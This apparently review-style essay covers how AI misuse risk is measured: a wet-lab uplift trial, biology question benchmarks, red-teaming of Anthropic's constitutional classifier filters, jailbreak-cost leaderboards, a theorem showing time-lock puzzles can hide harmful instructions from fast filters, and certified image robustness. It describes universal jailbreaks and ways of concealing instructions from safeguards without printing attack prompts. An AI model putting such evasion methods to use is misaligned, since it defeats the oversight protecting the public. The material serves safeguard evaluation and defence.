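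The trial can, however, rule out some of what people feared. While it was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict its outcome (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast was that 27% of the model group would finish. If that had been the true rate, a model group of 77 people would have produced four or fewer successes only about once in a million trials. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%. They also expected 30% of the internet group to succeed, so they mainly overestimated what novices could do, with or without a model.

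To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in participants' skill. They estimated that on a typical task of this kind, novices with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches that of the main outcome by coincidence.) This interval is Bayesian, so it can be read as a probability, unlike the confidence bounds behind the rule of three. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% chance that the true ratio lies inside the interval and an 85.5% chance that it is above 1.

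A modest benefit is therefore more likely than none, and an average benefit above 2.6-fold is unlikely. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than a planned one. It also estimates the benefit to the average novice, while biosecurity experts may be worried about the rare novice who is unusually able and persistent. If models turned failure into success for one novice in a hundred, a group of 77 would on average contain fewer than one such person.

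### Why high scores brought so little help

Both results can be correct because the two kinds of study measure different things. An expert writes each VCT question in precise technical language and supplies all the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, and judge whether the reply makes sense. The test also scores each answer separately, while in a laboratory one bad answer at a critical step can ruin the whole experiment. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

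The usual explanation for the gap is tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire through hands-on practice. Some of the trial's evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show a technique. Over the eight weeks, the model group came to see models as less helpful, while the internet group grew more convinced that models would have helped them.

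*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) complicates this account with a later look at the participants' notebooks and chats. It studied the second core task, in which participants had to select materials before doing any hands-on work. Only 29 people in the model group had both the right materials and a method that could work, and 12 of them (41%) finished the task. The original count implied about half that success rate, which looked like a failure of laboratory skill, because it included all 56 people who had requested the right materials. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

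The 41% may overstate the group's manual skill, since people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, about half of those who requested materials had already made a mistake in a step that can be done entirely on a computer, and the models had often given them incorrect advice about it. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with poorly worded requests. Better models could produce much more uplift if bad advice was the main obstacle in 2025, but the gain would be smaller if the main obstacle was a lack of manual skill.

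The trial might also understate what an attacker could do. Participants' only training in using language models was a four-hour introduction, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model to diagnose a problem. An attacker could also spend longer than eight weeks. On the other hand, the researchers simplified some tasks and supplied a working laboratory and every material needed, which someone working alone would have to obtain first. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out.

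### A fast test and a slow one

The main practical argument for question sets is that they are fast. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra, the OpenAI model that scored 61%, on 26 October 2026. Four days later, it delivered preliminary findings from the VCT and several other tests. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, so it had time to act on the findings.

The trial took a team of four more than a year. One of the people who ran it, writing for METR (2026), notes that developers released four new frontier models during the trial. The results came out in February 2026, six months after the last session and in the same month as Claude Opus 4.6. By then the main models in the trial were out of date. Money was less of an obstacle than time, since the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to develop the VCT.

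Question sets, like METR's software tasks, have poor construct validity, but a low score used to be a fairly good reason to think a model safe, because a model that knew far less than an expert was unlikely to turn a novice into one. A high score was never as good a reason to think a model dangerous. Now that models outscore experts on the VCT, developers can no longer use it as evidence that a model is safe, and they can't use it to estimate how large the risk is.

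The METR article proposes running trials about every six months and using them to calibrate the quick tests that developers run on each model between trials. This would work only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release. Developers who publish a model's weights cannot take them back if a trial later finds large uplift.

So far the calibration rests on one trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described trials with more advanced models as future work. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected little change. After learning the 2025 result, their median prediction was that 7% of the model group would succeed if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. Their forecasts for the first trial had been much too high.

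### Deciding without the evidence

Before such trials produce results, developers have to decide whether to release a model. On 17 July 2025, three weeks after the trial began, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code. Under OpenAI's safety policy, a model has "High" biological capability if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model met this definition, but applied the rating as a precaution and turned on the safeguards that go with it.

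The test results were mixed. On virology troubleshooting, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40%. On open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it did better than earlier models but worse than the median expert. SecureBio found that the agent also failed the hard VCT questions that o3 failed, but answered four out of ten questions that required deep literature searches, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought that inexperienced users would still need practical skill and judgement, and that the model's mistakes could set even semi-experienced people back by months. Their warning about mistakes matched what later happened in the trial.

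OpenAI based its decision on the trend. Its previous models had been close to the threshold, and it reasoned that a series of small improvements could push a model over it even if no single improvement looked decisive. Waiting for proof would also have been risky because safeguards take months to build. For this reason, the METR article urges companies to develop them before any trial shows the need.

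A simple calculation supports acting early. Let p be the probability that a model gives attackers serious help, H the harm that safeguards would prevent if it does, and C the burden of the safeguards, including refusals that hinder legitimate scientists. The safeguards are worth having when p × H is greater than C. If H is a thousand times C, a probability of just over 0.1% is enough, and no existing study could show that p is lower than that.

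The same reasoning makes the rating hard to withdraw. OpenAI used almost identical wording when it rated a version of GPT-5 later that summer, and it was still treating new models as High in August 2026, six months after the trial found no significant uplift. This is defensible, because the newer models are stronger than those in the trial. The July 2025 rating meant that OpenAI could no longer rely on the model's limited capabilities to keep people safe and would have to rely on safeguards instead. It did not establish that the model could help novices build weapons.

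## Testing safeguards against people who try to misuse a model

Developers who can no longer argue that a model is too weak to help with a weapon need evidence that its safeguards will hold. The main threat to those safeguards is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to give help its developers trained it to refuse. One jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, but the result is harder to interpret when skilled people try for weeks and find none.

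Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has published results from several rounds of attack and repair on one safeguard. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe filters that read the user's requests and the model's answers and block dangerous ones. They designed the filters mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on the vast majority of harmful requests in a field. They reason that a novice trying to make a weapon needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell a wrong answer from a right one, so an occasional successful jailbreak would not help them much. The laboratory trial with novices gives this reasoning some support.

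### From written rules to a filter

Anthropic's list of rules, which it calls a constitution, describes in ordinary language what the filters should allow and block. The list for chemical weapons, for instance, allows explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. Both kinds of rule matter because, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out in describing a more recent filter built from a constitution, most topics include both harmful and legitimate requests. A filter that learned only to recognise the topic of cyber attacks would also block people who study attacks to defend against them.

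A language model could apply such rules directly, but Sharma and colleagues found that filters trained on examples blocked more attacks and cost less to run. Anthropic therefore uses the rules to produce training examples. A language model without refusal training writes requests in every category, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. To get more examples, Anthropic has models translate, rephrase and rewrite these in the style of known jailbreaks. It also adds harmless requests from contractors so that the training data includes plenty of ordinary use.

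Anthropic then trains two language models on the examples to act as filters. The input filter classifies the request. As the model writes its answer, the output filter estimates after each token (a word or part of a word) the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops there. When a new danger comes up, developers can edit the list and generate new examples.

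A lower threshold blocks more attacks, but also more harmless requests. Sharma and colleagues looked for thresholds that blocked the most attacks while keeping false alarms on public collections of ordinary requests below fixed limits. The constitution is an informal specification with no mathematical definition of harm, so nobody can prove that a filter follows it, and developers have to check by attacking the filter.

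### Two tests and a public challenge

Anthropic first tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It invited 405 people to attack the prototype, gave them ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got the model to answer all ten. Over two months, 183 of them actively took part. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs and the participants' own reports that they spent about 4,720 hours on the attacks, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. The claim of "over 3,000" hours comes from this estimate.

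An answer counted if it contained at least half as much relevant detail as an unguarded model's answer. Another language model judged this against a checklist. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten questions. Under a stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

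The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so Anthropic could not have used it in a product. A filter's resistance to red teamers doesn't show that it is usable, because a filter that refused everything would also resist them.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version with smaller filters, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. In automated tests on chemical weapons, Claude blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts without the filters and over 95% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. This increase was not statistically significant, although it was more noticeable for harmless questions about chemistry. The filters also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

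The human red teamers therefore spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype that refused 44% of traffic. The 0.38-point figure belongs to the practical version, and the evidence for that version came from automated attacks.

Anthropic soon tested the method further in a public challenge. Its *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in one week of February 2025 trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak and another a borderline-universal one.

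This result is consistent with the earlier one. Even if every hour were an independent trial, finding no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours would, by the rule of three, rule out only rates above about one per 1,600 hours. A rate of one per 3,700 hours is well below that.

The challenge was also easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker might have to try out the instructions to learn whether they worked. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have investigated people who kept setting them off and updated the filters when someone got through.

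### Breach, repair and retest

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report on Anthropic's repairs, which began with more red teaming of the 2025 design. That design uses one filter to check the request and another to check the answer. Participants found 13 "high-risk" vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got the model to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of these attacks got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours' work by the participants' own count.

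The repair was a single filter that judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it. This took about 50% more computation to run, so Cunningham and colleagues next added a lighter filter in front, which checks everything and sends anything suspicious to the stronger one for a final decision. A false alarm at the first stage uses a little computing time but does not lead to a refusal, so the first filter can be oversensitive. In testing, it sent about 10% of traffic to the stronger filter.

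| Design | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost relative to the first design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 1 |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | about 1.5 |
| Cheap filter first, stronger filter second | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | about 0.3 |

The repair seems to have halved the rate at which people found serious vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If the first two designs were equally strong and the 15 vulnerabilities were spread randomly across the queries, there would be about a one-in-four chance of finding two or fewer in the second design. Anthropic also changed the questions and the prizes before it tested the third design. The evidence that cost fell is much stronger than the evidence that security improved.

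The final system of 2026 replaces the lightweight first filter with a probe, a simple formula that estimates harm from the guarded model's internal activity. The model already computes this activity, so the probe adds almost no compute. If the probe flags an exchange, a second stage combines the probe's estimate with that of a separate filter. This system uses one fortieth as much compute as the single filter for whole exchanges. That filter used 1.5 times as much as the 2025 design, so the new system uses about 27 times less than the 2025 design. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic in a trial where it did not block anything.

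Over more than 1,700 hours of red teaming, nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as universal only if it got the model to answer all eight questions in about as much detail as an unguarded model would. The four universal attacks on the 2025 design had to reach only half that detail. Because the newer definition is harder for an attack to meet, it is better to compare the systems by how often people found high-risk vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues report that the final system did best on that measure too.

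This feedback loop is far faster than that of laboratory trials. A red teamer can find a serious weakness within days, and developers can then fix it and invite people to attack the new version. Red teaming also reveals mistakes in the test itself. One report on the 2025 prototype seemed to describe a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let a little text through after the filter had flagged it. In the public challenge, the automatic grader sometimes refused to grade an answer, and Anthropic had to regrade submissions from two people who had come close to finishing.

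The loop of attacking safeguards, fixing them and testing them again is incomplete without the retest. The Decoder reports that AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking whether the final version worked. Developers who have published a model's weights can't complete the loop.

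### What counts as a good result

Researchers judge a safeguard by how often attacks succeed, how much skilled work a breach takes, how many harmless requests the safeguard refuses, and what it costs to run. They need all four measures because a safeguard can easily do well on the first two by refusing nearly everything.

The success rate depends heavily on which attacks the testers use. In Anthropic's automated test, 86% of attacks succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet without filters. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of human red teamers' prompts against a slightly earlier version of the model, also without filters, only about 14% succeeded. The automated set contained only prompts that worked on a model with no safeguards. The red teamers had often changed the meaning of their questions to get past the filters, and even a model with no refusal training gave a sufficiently harmful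 answer to only 16% of their prompts. Adding the input filter reduced the rate from 14% to 2%, and using both filters reduced it to 0.5%. Comparing different defences on the same prompts is more informative than a single success rate.

The hours of skilled work needed to break a safeguard are easier to relate to real attackers, who also have limited time. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on the first system and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The Institute still found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

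The two times measure somewhat different work, because the expert broke the first system using a weakness that was already public but had to develop a new attack for the second. If someone published the new attack, others might be able to break the second system in minutes until the developer repaired the weakness. The hours to a breach therefore measure how long the first attacker needs, and the speed of repair determines how many others can use the same attack.

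The 40-fold increase also doesn't describe the whole industry. The UK AI Security Institute found that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and that the defenses of even well-protected systems were often much weaker outside biology. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack, and the Institute thinks the developer's effort matters most.

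*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the nonprofit FAR.AI, measures robustness in dollars instead of hours. FAR.AI built software that combines known techniques into a very large number of attacks, ran it against four leading models, and estimated how much an attacker using it would need to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to cover every type of weapon tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak and put the cost at more than $14,000. These estimates are for an attacker with little skill. For some models, expert help multiplied the number of universal jailbreaks by about ten.

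Researchers also have to decide what counts as a breach. FAR.AI requires success on more than three quarters of the requests in a field, while Anthropic's contests required an answer to every question. The programmer Simon Willison objected to Anthropic's requirement when the 2025 results came out, because he thought a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still have revealed worrying gaps.

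The detailed results partly support his objection. No single report contained answers to all ten questions in half the detail of an unguarded model, but the red teamers as a group answered every question, and at least four reports contained an answer to even the hardest one.

Sharma and colleagues defend their criterion with a rough model of an attacker who needs help with a long series of steps. The best participant got six answers out of ten, so they assume the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of getting all the answers for ten steps is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A novice may need help with all ten steps, but a trained chemist who is stuck on only one has a 60% chance of getting what they need.

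An answer that counts as a breach may still be of little use. The checklists could not reliably separate dangerous instructions from general knowledge, and Sharma and colleagues think that many high-scoring answers were much less helpful than an unguarded model's would have been. Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues tested two of them on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from its normal 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. The difference worried them because attackers might find jailbreaks that do less damage to the model's abilities.

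### Who tested it, how hard, and when

A safeguard that withstands one group of testers may still fail against another. Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a jailbreak that made the third filter design in the table answer all eight questions in full detail. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

The result of a test also depends on how much effort the testers make. The prototype's red teamers were paid as soon as they got answers half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. FAR.AI held back some of its own attacks and warns that a clean result on its leaderboard is "not a certificate of safety".

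A result also becomes less reliable over time, because attackers learn. Published defences have often failed against testers who adapted their attacks to them, as earlier defences for image classifiers did. In February 2026, a month after Cunningham and colleagues published their results, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A statement such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,700 hours" should therefore include the date, the testers' skills and tools, and the definition of success.

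### A theorem about filters

Red teaming can't show whether some better filter would stop every attack. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) approach that question mathematically in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. Their coauthor Shafi Goldwasser also worked on the proof about undetectable backdoors.

Ball and colleagues consider a filter that reads each prompt before it reaches a powerful model that nobody has reason to trust. The filter has to accept nearly all innocent prompts, or it could succeed by rejecting everything. It also has to run much faster than the model. They think this speed requirement is realistic, because a developer with an equally powerful filter could use it in place of the model, and would then have to make sure that the filter was safe.

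Their main theorem is that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output and that no filter running significantly faster than the model can distinguish from the innocent ones. The result depends on the cryptographic assumption that time-lock puzzles exist.

A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve. The version in the proof asks for the remainder when r^(2^t) is divided by n, where n is the product of two secret primes p and q. The only known way to find it without the primes is to start with r and square t times, taking the remainder after each squaring. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so running computers in parallel helps little. Someone who knows the primes can shorten the work by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder when divided by (p −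 1)(q − 1).

If p = 7 and q = 11, then n = 77. With r = 2 and t = 10, the exponent is 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Dividing it by 6 × 10 = 60 leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴ = 16, the same as after ten rounds of squaring. With very large primes and a very large t, the shortcut is still quick, but repeated squaring can take as long as the puzzle's maker chooses.

The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in an otherwise innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but the filter doesn't have time to solve it. Without the solution, the filter can't detect that the prompt contains a hidden instruction.

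The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that Claude or any other real model is one. Ball and colleagues build a model that looks for these puzzles and solves them, and they accept that its behaviour is contrived. On innocent prompts, it almost always behaves exactly like the ordinary model they started from, so testing it on such prompts would be very unlikely to reveal the difference.

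The formal version also requires the filter to be much faster than the model. The filter's running time must grow more slowly than t^ε, for some ε below 1, while the model's grows at least as fast as t. The gap was much smaller for Anthropic's 2025 filters, which used nearly a quarter as much computing power as the model they guarded. Two further theorems remove the speed requirement and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for a practical computation. But they assume that the model works with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by having a public key whose matching private key only the model holds.

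Another theorem covers filters that screen the model's answers, including filters that run for longer than the model. It applies only when harm is hard to recognise, as in Ball and colleagues' example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. A filter might easily detect the harm in plainly written instructions for making a weapon, in which case the theorem would not apply.

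Ball and colleagues conclude that developers cannot make AI safe with filters that have no access to the model's internal workings. This conclusion is broader than the proofs support. The theorems refute the claim that fast external filters can protect every model, but a particular filter could still protect a particular model against most of its likely attackers.

The second claim depends on how much an attack costs in practice, which a worst-case theorem doesn't measure. The same theorem applies to all four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard, although the estimated cost of breaking them ranges from $58 to more than $14,000. Raising the cost can be worthwhile even if no filter is perfect. The UK AI Security Institute argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can delay dangerous abilities from becoming cheap and widely available, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

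Ball and colleagues answer the charge of artificiality by citing security weaknesses that once seemed purely theoretical but later led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a flaw that had seemed contrived in programs on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. These examples are a good reason to take the theorem seriously as a warning, but they don't show how likely such an attack is on current models.

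The theorem is most useful for showing that filters are weak when the model can work out things they can't. The Institute has noticed a practical version of this problem, in which a more capable model may be easier to attack if the weaker model monitoring it can't follow everything it understands. Developers who make filters cheaper risk widening this gap between the model and the filter. Cunningham and colleagues' probes avoid part of the problem because they read the results of the guarded model's own computation, and the theorem covers only filters that lack this access. But no theorem guarantees that the probes work, so the evidence for them still comes from red teaming.

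## One property both tested and proved: robustness to altered images

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture a label, such as "dog" or "truck", and a small change to the picture should not change its label. Researchers can define this property exactly, whereas nobody has an exact definition of the harm that language-model filters should block. Some researchers have tested the property by attacking classifiers and others have proved it, so it allows an unusually fair comparison of the two methods.

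Ordinary classifiers are not robust to altered images. An attacker can usually change a correctly labelled image, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier labels it wrongly. To measure the size of a change, researchers treat the image as a list of numbers from 0 to 1, one for each colour at each pixel. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change to any one number. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary distance in space. A classifier g is robust at an image x, within radius r, if g(x + δ) = g(x) for every change δ smaller than r.

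Empirical robustness is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly when researchers attack it within the radius. Certified robustness is the share that it labels correctly and for which researchers can prove that no change within the radius alters the label. The empirical figure may be too high because attackers may overlook a harmful change, and the certified figure may be too low because a proof method may fail to certify a robust image. If both use the same images, distance and radius, the true figure lies between them, apart from sampling error.

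### Nine defences retested

For years, researchers published defences that others soon broke. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) re-examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted that year, excluding any that came with proofs. They broke six completely and one partly, while keeping to the limits each paper had set for the attacker. The table gives four examples.

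| Defence | Accuracy in the original authors' tests | Accuracy when Athalye and colleagues attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding each colour value as a string of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Simplifying or rebuilding the image before classifying it | over 60% | 0% |
| Resizing and padding the image at random | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the image with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |

Most attacks search for a harmful change in small steps, guided by the gradient, which measures how altering each number would affect the classifier's error. Seven of the nine defences disrupted the gradient, so the usual search could no longer find the harmful changes, even though they still existed.

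The designers had attacked their own defences, and some had tried quite hard to break them. But people who design a defence against the attacks they know tend to test it with those same attacks, and they have little reason to keep going when the attacks fail. One team had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a practical way to carry it out, and the defence's accuracy fell to zero.

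Some of the mistakes were visible in the published results. An attacker who can see inside a classifier should do at least as well as one who can't, but one defence was 80% accurate when its developers attacked it with full access and only 67% accurate on altered images made for a different classifier. The full-access attack was therefore not working properly. Athalye and colleagues suggest a similar check, in which testers let the attack change the image without limit. It should then succeed every time, because it could replace the whole picture, so any failure means the attack is faulty.

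Athalye and colleagues also recommend that researchers state exactly what an attacker may know and do, publish their code, and finish by testing the completed defence with a newly designed attack. Only four of the nine teams had released all their code. Testers of language-model safeguards count the hours a breach takes, but Athalye and colleagues do not consider a defence more robust because it slows an attack from one second to ten. This seems right for attacks that a computer can run unattended, but less so when each attempt requires skilled human work.

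Two defences survived, and both used adversarial training, in which developers add altered images to the training data so that the classifier learns to label them correctly. Their accuracy under attack was 47% and 15%, and Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the claims made for either defence. Someone with a better attack might still disprove them.

### Turning noise into a proof

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to prove robustness without analysing the network. They start with any classifier f, called the base classifier, and build a new one, g, from it. g gives an image the label that f is most likely to give a copy of that image with random noise added to every pixel value. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Cohen and colleagues first train f on noisy images, because ordinary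 classifiers do badly on them.

Suppose that f gives the most common label with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. The theorem is that g gives the same label to every image within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. For example, 99% of the distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the certified radius is 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16.

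The noisy copies form a cloud around the original image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the whole cloud. In the worst case, every copy with a different label lies beyond a flat boundary, and the attacker moves the cloud straight towards it. If 99% of the cloud is on the near side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5, that distance is 2.326 × 0.5 = 1.16. Until the centre reaches the boundary, more than half of the copies still get the original label, so g's answer stays the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of labels is worse for the defender.

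The theorem holds however f works, so it applies to networks of any size. No larger R can be proved from p_A and p_B alone, because for any change to the image larger than R, there is a base classifier with the same p_A and p_B for which g's output would differ.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correctly labelled within a radius of 0.5, 37% within 1.0 and 12% within 3.0. Larger radii require more noise, which also makes the classifier less accurate on unaltered images. The classifier they used for a radius of 0.5 labelled 67% of these correctly, and the noisier one for 3.0 labelled 44%.

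### How sure the certificate is

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They classify 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the most common label, then classify 100,000 new copies and count how many get that label. They compute a lower confidence bound on p_A from this count and use 1 minus the bound for p_B. If the bound is 50% or less, they issue no certificate.

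They set the confidence level at 99.9%, so the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of issuing a false certificate for any given image. If 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, the lower bound is about 99.0%, which gives the radius of 1.16 calculated above.

This is closely related to the rule of three. If all n copies get the same label, the lower bound on p_A is 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.5, the certified radius is then about 1.23 for 1,000 copies and about 1.91 for 100,000, so using a hundred times as many copies extends the radius by only 55%. The paper lists 0.5 as the best noise level for a radius of 2.0, which is probably a misprint, because that noise level can't certify a radius so large with 100,000 copies.

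But sampling works much better here than in tests of language models, because the defenders generate the noise themselves. The samples are therefore independent and come from exactly the distribution in the theorem. The theorem then turns a success rate on random noise into a guarantee against every change within the radius, including changes an attacker chooses carefully.

The 49% is a weaker kind of claim than the certificates behind it. Cohen and colleagues tested 500 images, so the figure has a margin of error of about four percentage points, and it applies only to photographs like those in ImageNet. A user can compute a new certificate for a different photograph, but this took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per image. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test images would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network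 to predict the result of the sampling.

The classifier in the theorem also differs slightly from the one that people would use. The program estimates g's answer from a limited number of copies and abstains if the vote is too close. With 100 copies it abstained on 12% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, and with 10,000 on 1%. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could force it to abstain by altering an image by slightly less than the certified radius, even though the theorem rules out a different answer from g.

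### Changes the certificate doesn't cover

A radius of 0.5 is small. On the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, it allows a change of about four steps to each of 1,000 pixels. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, each number changes by a third of a step.

Athalye and colleagues often let attackers change every number by up to 0.031, or about eight steps, which is also too little for a person to see. Changing every number in the same image by the full 0.031 gives an ℓ2 distance of about 12, or 24 times the certified radius. Such an attack could succeed on every certified image without contradicting the theorem.

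This mismatch makes some results hard to interpret. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies smoothing to a program that looks for intrusions into computer networks. The program's accuracy under attack was up to 30 percentage points higher than its certified accuracy. The attacks may have been weak, or the certificates too cautious. But the researchers measured the attacks in ℓ∞ and the certificates in ℓ2, so the true robustness need not lie between the two figures. They describe the comparison as a consistency check only.

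Recent results are also hard to compare with the 49%, which was the 2019 figure and not a limit on the method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports 86% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 70% for the best older method in its comparison. At a radius of 3.0, the figures are 81% and 29%. These results are for CIFAR-10, a set of much smaller images in ten categories, and for ℓ1 distance, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. The method also replaces the network near each image with a simpler linear approximation, while Cohen and colleagues needed no assumption about the network. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends smoothing to models that handle both pictures and text.

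People want pictures that look the same to get the same label. Turning a photograph by two degrees or dimming it slightly hardly changes how it looks, but can move it far outside the certified radius. Researchers can prove robustness to some other kinds of change by defining each one mathematically. But they have no formula for "looks the same to a person", so they can't prove that their list of changes is complete. A specification, the precise statement that someone proves, can therefore differ from what people wanted when they wrote it.

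### Extending proof to whole systems

A classifier's label depends only on the image and the program, so a proof of robustness doesn't have to describe the outside world. Proofs of most other safety properties do, because whether an action harms someone depends on its consequences. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose a way to prove claims about consequences.

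Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainties that nobody can assign a probability to. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. One critic took this as a promise that complex systems would never fail. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a researcher in the field, replied that the specification can be a limit on the probability of harm.

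Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for the most capable systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade once engineers had a deeper theory. The comparison supports using theory together with measurement, since engineers can also measure the strength of steel and the weight of traffic. It is much less clear what the equivalent measurements would be for an AI system that advises millions of people.

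The main objection is that nobody can prove that the world model and the specification are right. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the paper, answers it in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She accepts that no model matches the world perfectly, but argues that a model only has to be sound, meaning that everything it implies is true. For example, a model that gives only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature can be sound without predicting the exact temperature. If the equipment is safe up to 80 degrees, that limit is enough to prove it safe.

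It is hard to find a bound that is both true and useful. If engineers could be sure only that the temperature would stay below 100, the model would still be sound, but they couldn't use it to prove that equipment that fails at 80 would keep working. One critic, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the proposal, called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. Another asked how anyone could build such a model of human psychology, which would be needed to prove that an AI system won't manipulate its users. Ammann's examples of useful applications, such as aviation and railways, come from fields where engineers already have good models. Her reply is convincing for systems like these but leaves the question about psychology open.

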